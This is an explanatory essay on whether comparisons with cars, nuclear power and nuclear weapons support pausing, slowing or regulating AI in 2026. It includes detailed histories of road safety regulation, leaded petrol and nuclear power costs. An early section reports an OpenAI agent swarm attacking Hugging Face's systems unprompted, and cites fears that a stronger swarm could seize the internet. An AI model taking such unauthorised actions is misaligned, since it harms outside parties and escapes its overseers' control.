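# Comparing AI with cars, nuclear energy and other dual-use technologies: do the comparisons justify a pause or faster defence?

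## What is being argued when AI is compared with cars or nuclear energy?

People who disagree about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies that brought both benefit and harm. One argument is that governments regulated cars rather than banning them, so they can also regulate AI while people are using it. Another comparison is with nuclear power, which several countries slowed down or stopped building. As a result, coal-fired power stations kept running in place of reactors, and their smoke killed people. People draw opposite lessons from nuclear weapons. Some say treaties restrained the weapons, so rivals can agree to hold back. Others say the treaties did not restrain them enough, since nine states now have the bomb.

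### The dispute over pace in 2026

These comparisons have had a practical use since September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies began to ask for a slowdown themselves. In July, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, took this as a warning to the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that developers improve their models more slowly, with outside evaluators watching and, if possible, with China taking part. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. President Trump refused. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and dismissed the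 executives' concerns as "a hoax". His former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the leading companies of trying to lock in their advantage through rules that would hold back newer rivals.

The refusal was only partial. That autumn the White House published an accord that favoured outside evaluators, and it took steps towards an incident hotline with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and asked for legislation. Within hours OpenAI called for limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Earlier that month a group had claimed that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Congress may now take up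 the matter. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also mention a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety and the FRONTIER Act, a bill under revision that would require audits where AI systems help to build their successors.

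### The policies at stake

"Pause", "freeze" and "slowdown" mean different things, though much of the commentary uses them interchangeably. A historical case that supports one of them may have no bearing on another.

A pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems more capable than today's, and one developer can do it alone. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic's step in November was narrower. It delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a mass of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) points out that smaller-scale research at the company continues, so the word "pause" overstates the change. A developer that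 acts alone needs nobody's consent, and Sacks told the executives that if their models frighten them, they should slow down and stop pretending that they need permission. But an opinion writer for Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, imagines OpenAI giving a model six more months of safety tests while Anthropic and Google carry on at full speed. In that scenario, OpenAI could lose its lead, and another company would release the risky system anyway.

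A coordinated pause binds several or all developers. It is usually called a moratorium when the parties agree, or a government orders them, to suspend a defined kind of research or activity. Coordination removes the fear of being the only one to stop, but it creates other problems. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal deal to slow AI development, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). In the same report, David Bellamy, a scientist at a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, says his institute's model is about six months behind the best. He says an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. That follows if the freeze covers everyone, but a limit on the leaders alone would have the opposite effect, since his institute could use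 the time to catch up.

A slowdown, which its advocates in 2026 often call pacing, reduces the rate of development without halting it. Amodei wants a slowdown. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics of a freeze are therefore objecting to something he has not proposed, although some of their worries about market power also apply to a slowdown. Other critics think he asks for far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate", and he doubts that a race to set standards is worth having if it comes with a race to build the technology.

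Regulation during development lets companies set the pace but requires them to test their products, disclose information about them, obtain licences and accept liability for damage. The line between this and a slowdown is blurry, because strict tests take time to pass.

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as tools that find and repair security flaws in software before criminals use them. It doesn't require a pause, but it can accompany a slowdown, and some people want both. Amodei, for example, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

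Nonproliferation is a separate policy that limits how many actors acquire a dangerous capability. A government can develop a technology at full speed at home while trying to keep others from acquiring it. For AI, the main instrument is export controls on advanced chips, and American policy on these has wavered. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report from the licensing records that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Members of both parties are now pushing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

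### The form of the argument

Using an old technology to support any of these policies requires an argument from analogy, an inference that what held for one case will hold for another because the two share relevant features. The argument has the following form.

1. Case A had feature F.
2. Case A had outcome O.
3. AI has feature F.
4. So expect outcome O with AI.

The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true, so this argument is not a proof. It can also fail because AI lacks F, or because F did not cause O, in which case finding F in AI is no reason to expect O. Even if AI has F and F did cause O, some difference between the cases, called a disanalogy, may outweigh F.

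An article in Financial Express gives an example of the form. It argues that governments responded to the dangers of more powerful cars with driving licences, speed limits, safety standards and traffic rules, rather than by stopping their development, and that something similar could work for AI. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made much the same comparison in 2023. The article doesn't state F, which people usually leave out. A fair reconstruction of F is that cars were dangerous in a way that let governments write and correct the rules while the public was driving. The outcome O is that society kept the benefits and reduced the danger without halting the industry.

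The same article gives a reason to doubt that AI has that feature. A car's brakes don't change within hours of passing a test, but a model can gain new capabilities as its developer scales it up, so a regulator may be certifying something whose behaviour is still changing.

Whether licences and speed limits made driving safer is a question about roads and drivers, not AI. These rules may have helped, but so may better roads and emergency medicine. If those improvements contributed, the rules deserve less of the credit and are a weaker model for AI policy.

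AI may also differ from cars in the size of its worst accident. A car crash kills the people in and around the car, and the authorities can learn from it and change the rules before the next one. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the whole internet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, relying on learning from accidents is a poor plan, and this difference outweighs many similarities. The car comparison holds up fairly well on this point if Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is right that people overstate the risks of AI. Both men have money at stake, but they disagree about what AI systems will soon be able to do, and the history of cars can't settle that.

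### Dual-use as the shared feature

When people compare AI with nuclear technology, F is often that both are dual-use. Broadly, a dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends, but export-control law uses the term more narrowly for technology that serves both civil and military ends.

Nuclear technology fits both senses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb, and a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. Cars fit only the broad sense, in that they provide transport but also kill people in crashes. Armies use cars too, but an ordinary family car gives an army no weapon it lacked, and governments do not control its export on military grounds.

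AI is dual-use in both senses. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls it inherently dual-use because models that help with drug design may also help someone make a new pathogen. On the military side, Anthropic says it has disrupted attempts to use its Claude models to develop software for missiles and armed drones.

Calling AI dual-use supports the nuclear comparison less than it seems to. In the broad sense, nearly every useful tool is dual-use, including kitchen knives and fertiliser, and their histories have little in common. Even the narrow sense covers both enriched uranium, which few states have in weapons grade, and strong encryption software, which spread around the world despite American export controls in the 1990s. So being dual-use probably did not produce the restraint that people admire in the nuclear case. Makrehchi suggests part of what did when he notes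 that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once somebody releases their weights, the numbers that a model consists of after training. An argument from nuclear weapons to AI therefore has to identify something in AI that is similarly scarce, and the usual candidate is advanced chips.

### One case, opposite policies

Nuclear power can be used to support opposite recommendations. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up the approval of energy projects. He contrasted American "red tape, regulation and endless litigation" with China, which by his count had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years while the United States had built one. He did not mention data centres in his remarks, but his White House has said that the law will help companies build more of them, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy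 projects*. His comparison presents delay as harmful. Three days earlier, Amodei had used a nuclear comparison to illustrate prudent delay. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei calls this rule a "control rod", after the rods that keep a reactor's chain reaction in check, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

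Amodei borrows a term from driving when he calls for a legal "speed limit" on AI, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may build its own successor without human involvement. His limit would restrict development itself, whereas a road speed limit restricts drivers and leaves engineers free to design faster engines. That is why the Financial Express article could list speed limits among the rules that let car development continue.

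The table sets out pairs of readings that each case allows.

| Case | Read against slowing AI | Read for slowing or restricting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Governments wrote the rules while the industry grew | Many people died before the rules came, so rules should come sooner |
| Nuclear power | Fewer reactors meant more coal smoke and more deaths | Strict licensing kept a dangerous machine under control |
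| Nuclear weapons | Rivals built them anyway, so whoever holds back loses | Treaties limited arsenals and helped to keep most states from building a bomb |
| Early genetic engineering | The harm that scientists feared did not appear, so the halt gained little | Scientists stopped, agreed on safety rules and then resumed |

The two readings in each row can both be true. They differ on which outcome matters and on what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who blames strict nuclear licensing for deaths from coal has to estimate how many more reactors would have been built under looser rules. It is harder to estimate how many accidents strict licensing prevented, which is necessary to credit it with improving safety.

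Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for the new DNA techniques, with the Boeing 737 Max, an airliner whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The suggested explanation for the difference is competition for money, since commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, while scientific rivals may. AI developers are commercial rivals on a very large scale. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. If competition for money does explain the difference, Asilomar is weak evidence that AI companies will keep a voluntary pause, and the Boeing case supports rules that bind all of them.

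## How did cars become safer, and what did the wait cost?

Bill Gates made the best-known version of the car comparison in his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He wrote that the first crash came soon after the first cars, and that people responded with speed limits and other rules instead of a ban. He thought AI was at the stage cars had reached before speed limits and seat belts. He also opposed a temporary halt, arguing that criminals would go on making new tools and the people trying to stop them had to keep up. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, took this as a dig at the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had asked for in an open letter.

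Gates explicitly confined his argument to risks that already existed or soon would, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and job losses. He set aside AI that could learn any subject or pursue goals of its own, so his comparison did not cover the kind of system that Amodei and others now want to slow down.

### What Gates changed his mind about

On 26 August 2026 Gates published a much gloomier essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). News reports that week quoted him calling the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different". He was talking about jobs, in an interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried in *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed, and he doesn't believe AI will do the same.

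In an abridged version of the essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates writes that analogies to the effects of past innovations "are misleading" because people can adopt AI very quickly and it can substitute for human thought. The move from farms to offices took generations and created work that needed human minds. Personal computers took 20 years to change working life, as Good Morning America reports from the essay. Gates expects AI to affect law, customer service, software and manufacturing over about a decade, according to Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates’s 5,784-Word Warning on AI*. His argument isn't specifically about cars, but it weakens the car comparison on its most important point, because a society that corrects its mistakes as it goes needs time to do so.

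His views on security and control have also changed. In 2023 he hoped defenders with the latest tools would find software flaws before criminals did. He now says attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses. He told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for many years from now, but is no longer convinced. He would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he expects commercial and geopolitical pressure to prevent one.

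Gates still looks to older technologies for models of regulation, but he no longer trusts that there is time to write the rules after the damage. He wants an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the ozone treaties. He also wants governments to require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, because such a model could help someone engineer a disease.

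Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, objects that people who invent technologies generally fail to predict what follows. If so, that is as much a reason to doubt Gates's optimism in 2023 as his alarm in 2026. The history of cars is a better guide than either of his predictions.

### The first rules became looser, not tighter

Britain regulated early road vehicles strictly. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. It required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind heavy steam engines, which broke up roads and frightened horses. In 1878 it dropped the national flag requirement, but somebody still had to walk in front. In August 1896 it freed vehicles under three tons from these rules and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles per hour,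 which officials then cut to 12.

In the same month, a car giving demonstration rides at Crystal Palace in London struck and killed Bridget Driscoll. She is often described as the first person killed by a car, although a steam carriage had killed the naturalist Mary Ward in Ireland in 1869. According to the insurer Allianz (2018), the car that hit Driscoll was moving at 4 miles per hour, and its driver had three weeks' experience and had not been told which side of the road to use. RoadPeace, a British charity for crash victims, says he had apparently tampered with the drive belt so that the car could go at twice its intended speed. The jury ruled the death accidental, nobody prosecuted the driver, and the coroner said it must never happen again. The new, higher speed limit took effect three months later.

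Gates's 2023 account is wrong about the order of events, at least for Britain. Drivers there needed a licence from 1903 but didn't have to pass a test until 1935. Parliament abolished the general speed limit for cars in 1930, then restored one for built-up areas after more than 7,300 people died on the roads in 1934.

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes cite Britain's red-flag law as a warning against panic. The law probably discouraged British inventors, and by the 1890s French and German firms were well ahead of them. But American firms were also behind the French, and the United States had no national red-flag law, so the law can't fully explain why Britain lagged. It's also an odd example of panic about a new invention, since Parliament passed it two decades before Karl Benz built his petrol car.

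In the United States, individual states introduced the rules piecemeal. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, and New York passed a drink-driving law in 1910. South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954, decades after Ford's Model T had made driving common. The number of registered cars rose from about 8,000 in 1900 to some 23 million in 1929.

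The deaths angered the public. American newspapers of the 1910s wrote of "death cars" and "modern Moloch", as the University of Geneva recounts, and by the 1920s the car industry was leading a safety movement of its own. *Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) describes a 1923 proposal in Cincinnati to require a mechanical governor that would stop cars in the city from going faster than 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned against it, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. For the next four decades, safety policy concentrated on drivers, pedestrians and roads, while manufacturers largely decided how safe to make their cars.

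### Belts, Nader and the law of 1966

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin had designed to hold both the chest and the hips. The company let its rivals use the patent for free. Bohlin later studied 28,000 Swedish accidents and found no deaths among belt wearers in crashes below 60 miles per hour, while unbelted people had died at speeds as low as 12. Even with the patent free to use, American manufacturers still treated belts mostly as an optional extra.

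Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked this attitude in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). His central argument was that drivers will always make mistakes, so engineers should design cars in which people survive the "second collision", when their bodies hit the inside of the car a moment after the car hits something else. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and when this came out, the company's president apologised before a Senate committee. The scandal did at least as much as the book to persuade Congress to act.

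Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The act empowered the federal government to set safety standards for new cars and led to the creation of the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The first standards took effect in 1968 and required, among other things, seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver.

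Nader's first chapter accused the Chevrolet Corvair of a dangerous tendency to go out of control, but government tests published in 1972 found that it handled no worse than comparable cars. The case for designing cars around the second collision did not depend on the Corvair and held up.

Putting seat belts in cars did not get people to wear them. In 1974 new American cars would not start unless the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the device within the year. By the early 1980s only about one in seven Americans wore a belt. In 1984, 25 years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear seat belts. Nationwide use is now around 91 per cent.

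### The dispute over airbags

Airbags took even longer, although regulators wanted them early. NHTSA issued a rule in 1970 that would have required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the driver. The industry said the technology was unready and expensive, and successive administrations delayed, weakened or revived the rule. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered passive protection for cars from 1982 and estimated that it would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The Reagan administration withdrew the order in 1981.

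The agency withdrew the rule because manufacturers were planning to meet it with automatic belts that owners could detach, so it no longer expected much benefit. In 1983 the Supreme Court found this reasoning inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. The court also said that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress required front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, 28 years after the first rule.

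Estimates differ on how many people died because of the delay. The 1977 forecast of 12,000 lives saved a year was too high for airbags alone. NHTSA credits front airbags with saving about 2,800 people in 2017, when most people in cars were also wearing belts. The figure would probably have been higher in the 1980s, when few people wore belts. Even if airbags had saved only 2,000 people a year, a decade's delay would have meant 20,000 deaths.

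The manufacturers' safety worries had some basis, however. Early airbags inflated so hard that they killed some of the people they hit, mostly children and small adults. NHTSA attributes more than 290 deaths to them between 1990 and 2008. It changed its rules in 1997 to allow gentler airbags, and later models killed very few people. Mandating airbags in 1973 would have saved many more people than it killed, but the first designs would still have needed correcting.

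### Why deaths rose while driving became safer

According to official American figures, road deaths per mile driven have fallen by about 95 per cent since 1921, but the annual number of deaths quadrupled before it started to fall.

| Year | Road deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 55 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 31,200 | 206 | 15.1 |
| 1950 | 33,200 | 458 | 7.2 |
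| 1966 | 50,900 | 926 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 1,260 | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 44,600 | 2,144 | 2.1 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 3,026 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 43,200 | 3,140 | 1.4 |
| 2024 (early estimate) | 39,300 | 3,280 | 1.2 |

Between 1921 and 1972, US deaths per mile driven fell by more than 80%, but annual driving grew to 23 times its 1921 level, so annual deaths roughly quadrupled. After 1972, deaths per mile fell faster than driving grew, so annual deaths declined. In 2024 there were about 12 deaths per 100,000 people, almost the same as in 1921. Americans have offset much of the gain in safety per mile by driving more.

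When a technology spreads quickly, the total harm it causes can rise for half a century even if regulators make each use safer every year.

The 1966 act is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the death rate was already falling before there were any federal vehicle standards. It fell by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1921 and 1966, and by about 2.6 per cent a year after that. Better roads, traffic signals, more experienced drivers and better medical care must explain much of the earlier fall, and they continued to help later. But progress had stopped by the time Congress acted, and the rate was higher in 1966 than in 1960. Early gains also tend to be the easiest, so the earlier trend might not have continued without standards.

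The annual figures add up to about 1.4 million road deaths between 1921 and 1965. No law could have prevented most of these deaths, but the science needed for collapsible steering columns and lap belts already existed in, say, 1940.

### Estimating the lives saved

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015), the most thorough study of the subject, NHTSA statistician Charles Kahane estimated that these technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than half of the total, collapsible steering systems for about 80,000 and front airbags for about 43,000. The number of lives saved each year grew from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

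Kahane estimated the number of lives saved from the number of people who died. Suppose a belt cuts the risk of death in a crash by a proportion *e*. If *D* belt wearers died, then about *D*/(1 − *e*) would have died without belts, so belts saved about *D* × *e*/(1 − *e*). NHTSA puts *e* at about 45 per cent for people in the front seats of cars. At that rate, for every 100 belt wearers who died, about 182 would have died without belts, and belts saved about 82. Kahane repeated this for each technology, removing them one at a time from newest to oldest so as not to count the same life twice. He had detailed records of fatal crashes only from 1975 onwards, so he extrapolated for earlier years.

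The value of *e* is the most important input. A simple comparison of belted and unbelted drivers would exaggerate it, because careful people are more likely to wear belts. Researchers reduce this problem by comparing the driver and front passenger in the same crash when only one of them wore a belt.

Kahane's total includes devices that manufacturers fitted before any rule required them, so it measures the effect of the technology, whether or not regulation required it. It also depends on the assumption that people would have driven the same way, and had the same crashes, in less safe cars. Economists had been disputing that assumption for 40 years.

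### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that if a car protects its driver better, fast or careless driving is less dangerous for the driver, so people will do more of it. Engineering studies at the time implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required devices. Peltzman estimated how deaths had depended on income, speed, alcohol, young drivers and other factors between 1947 and 1965, then used those estimates to predict deaths from 1966 to 1972. About as many people died as he had predicted for a world without the standards. His yearly data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died, as his theory implied.

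The idea is sensible, and some later studies found signs of it. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner (1995), in *Are Drivers of Air-Bag-Equipped Cars More Aggressive?*, concluded from insurance and accident data that they were. But Peltzman's finding that drivers cancel out the whole benefit has not held up. John Graham and Steven Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, showed that it depended heavily on the mathematical form of his equation. Other reasonable forms implied that the standards had saved many lives.

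State belt laws later provided a better test, because states adopted them in different years. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used this variation in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The laws saved fewer lives than the government had predicted. Kahane's total may therefore be somewhat too high, but these data do not show drivers changing their behaviour enough to cancel out the whole benefit.

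### Leaded petrol

Cars also caused a harm that regulators failed to correct for decades. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and some public-health scientists warned at once against spreading it through city streets.

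In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Several cities and states banned the fuel, and in May 1925 its maker suspended sales while the US Surgeon General appointed a panel of experts. This response resembles what advocates of an AI pause want. The panel had about seven months, in which it examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. It reported no good grounds for a ban, provided that the industry handled the compound carefully, but warned that slower damage might appear after longer exposure and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next 40 years scientists paid by the industry did most of the research.

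The suspension failed because seven months of testing could reveal acute poisoning in adults, but not a slight loss of intelligence in children who breathe small amounts of lead for years. Researchers demonstrated that loss convincingly only in the 1970s. Efforts to reduce smog also helped regulators. Manufacturers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975, and lead ruins them, so new cars needed unleaded petrol anyway. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

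*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben, 2022) estimates the damage by combining national blood tests with records of leaded petrol use, which allowed it to include people born before the tests began. It estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children. It puts the total loss at 824 million IQ points, with the largest losses among people born in the late 1960s. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, too small to notice in any one child. Petrol was the main source of this lead but not the only one, and the figures for older people come from a model.

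### What made correction possible

Car crashes and leaded petrol came from the same industry, in the same country and partly under the same laws, but people could learn from crashes more easily. A crash has a time and a place, and investigators can often find out what killed the victim. There were tens of thousands of fatal crashes a year, so statisticians could measure whether a new steering column helped. Society could also survive each crash. Lead harmed far more people, but nobody could prove the harm from a single case.

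Opponents of slowing AI can fairly argue from this history that a technology that kills tens of thousands of people a year may still be worth having, and that stopping it early may be a mistake. A halt to car development in 1921 would have preserved cars that killed 20 times as many people per mile as today's. Continued engineering produced much of the improvement. But inventing the seat belt did not require faster or more powerful cars, so this history supports continued safety work more than faster development in general.

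People who want rules before the damage is done have the stronger case on timing. Most Americans took decades to start wearing seat belts, even though the harm was visible and the remedy was cheap, and manufacturers delayed airbags for nearly three decades after regulators first asked for them. Gates was right in 2023 that nobody banned cars, but his phrase "we adopted" rules omits how long that took and how many people died in the meantime. If AI spreads as fast as he now expects, legislators who move as slowly as they did on cars will be regulating systems that developers have already replaced.

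The relevant lesson depends on the kind of AI harm. Voice-cloning fraud, like car crashes, has identifiable victims and happens often enough to count, so governments can probably correct their rules as they go. They can't rely on later corrections for an attack that does irreversible damage the first time. Gates worries that AI companions will stunt children's social development, a harm closer to that of leaded petrol. If he is right, no single conversation will prove it, and a few months of safety tests before release would be as uninformative as the panel's seven months in 1925. Researchers would have to follow children for years, starting before most of them use the product.

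## What did slowing nuclear power cost, and what did it prevent?

Most rules for cars came late. People who oppose slowing AI prefer the comparison with nuclear power, where they think governments became too cautious too early.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, blames the precautionary principle for keeping civilian nuclear power small, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". The principle holds, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm before scientists can prove it will happen. Andreessen applies the same reasoning to AI, which he expects to save lives. According to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, he thinks impeding AI in any way amounts to killing people.

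He also claims that people invented the principle to stop nuclear power, but legal scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s. One of its first uses there was against air pollution, which he blames the principle for causing.

Jeffrey Heninger, who has researched technologies that societies chose not to pursue, drew nearly the opposite lesson in the same year. He thinks ordinary institutions can hold back a valuable technology for about 50 years, so a long pause in AI would not need the global police state that some critics of a pause fear. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that Americans would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, kept adding requirements until new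 plants became unprofitable, and ordinary life continued. He accepts that this probably slowed economic growth.

Andreessen and Heninger disagree about whether the slowdown was a mistake, but both assume that precaution caused it. If reactors had become a bad investment anyway, the slowdown is weaker evidence for both their arguments.

### Orders collapsed before Three Mile Island

Soviet engineers first fed nuclear electricity into a grid in 1954, and Britain opened the first full-scale station in 1956. American utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s and ordered more than 40 in 1973 alone. They ordered 28 in 1974 and only 13 over the next four years. The boom in orders had been over for more than four years when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after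 1973.

One reason was that Americans needed less new electricity than utilities had expected. Consumption had grown by about 7 per cent a year, doubling every decade, but growth fell by more than half after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well as nuclear ones. Demand seems to matter in other countries too. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) cites Fuhrmann's finding that countries build more reactors as their economies develop.

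Reactors were also becoming more expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) collected construction costs, excluding interest, for reactors in seven countries. Costs per kilowatt nearly tripled among American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. High interest rates in the late 1970s then made slow projects even more expensive.

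Regulation contributed to this increase. In 1971 a court ruled that regulators had to review each plant's environmental effects properly. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled safety equipment, and the NRC wrote new fire rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded changes to plants that were already half built. But in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute over half of the American cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They also found that safety rules explain only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. France also regulated its reactors, but it built more than 50 from the 1970s onwards with a much smaller rise in costs. Its one state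 utility ordered the same few designs repeatedly.

Public fear was decisive in some countries. Austrians voted in November 1978, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, not to open a plant that was already finished. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after Chernobyl, and their government closed the remaining reactors. In the United States, weak demand and rising costs ended the nuclear boom, while regulation and fear made it harder to start another. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* makes protest and fear of accidents central to its account of the slowdown, which gives them too much weight in the American case.

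American companies struggled when they tried to build reactors again. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors in 2017. By then, the estimated cost of a similar pair in Georgia had risen from $14 billion to $23 billion, and the final cost was more than $30 billion. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) put the cost of recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each and their construction time at four to six years.

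China's reactors are a problem for Heninger's argument. China opened its first nuclear power station in the 1990s and now has nearly 60 reactors. American institutions slowed nuclear power at home, but their example didn't stop a rival from building reactors.

### How many deaths did reactors prevent?

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The public backlash prompted two NASA climate scientists, Kharecha and Hansen, to estimate how many lives nuclear power had saved, as they explain in State of the Planet (2013), a Columbia University publication. Their paper, *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), is the best-known work on the subject. In it, they considered what would have happened if fossil fuel power stations had generated all the electricity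 that nuclear plants produced from 1971 to 2009.

For each country and year, the calculation multiplies the amount of nuclear electricity by the death rate of the fuels that would have replaced it minus the death rate of nuclear power. The rates include deaths from mining accidents as well as air pollution. The last column below converts these rates into deaths for the yearly output of one large reactor, about 7.4 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours).

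| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour (range) | Deaths per reactor's worth of electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 (7.15–114) | about 210 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 (0.7–11.2) | about 21 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 (no range given) | about 0.5 |

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced any reactor that produced more than 65 per cent of its maximum output and that gas would have replaced the rest, giving a mix of 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. On that basis, they estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths, including an average of 76,000 a year in the 2000s. The uncertainty in the total is about a factor of four in either direction. They put deaths from nuclear power over the whole period at 4,900, which they thought was probably an overestimate.

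Kharecha and Hansen's assumption about coal is the weakest part of their estimate. If gas had replaced every reactor, the same method would give only about a tenth as many deaths, fewer than 200,000. Their death rate for coal is also uncertain because it comes from European studies. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* mentions a National Research Council estimate that replacing all American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year. The reactors produced about 780 terawatt-hours that year, so Kharecha and Hansen's rate would imply more than 20,000 deaths. But they left out climate change and non-fatal illness, which would make fossil fuels look worse.

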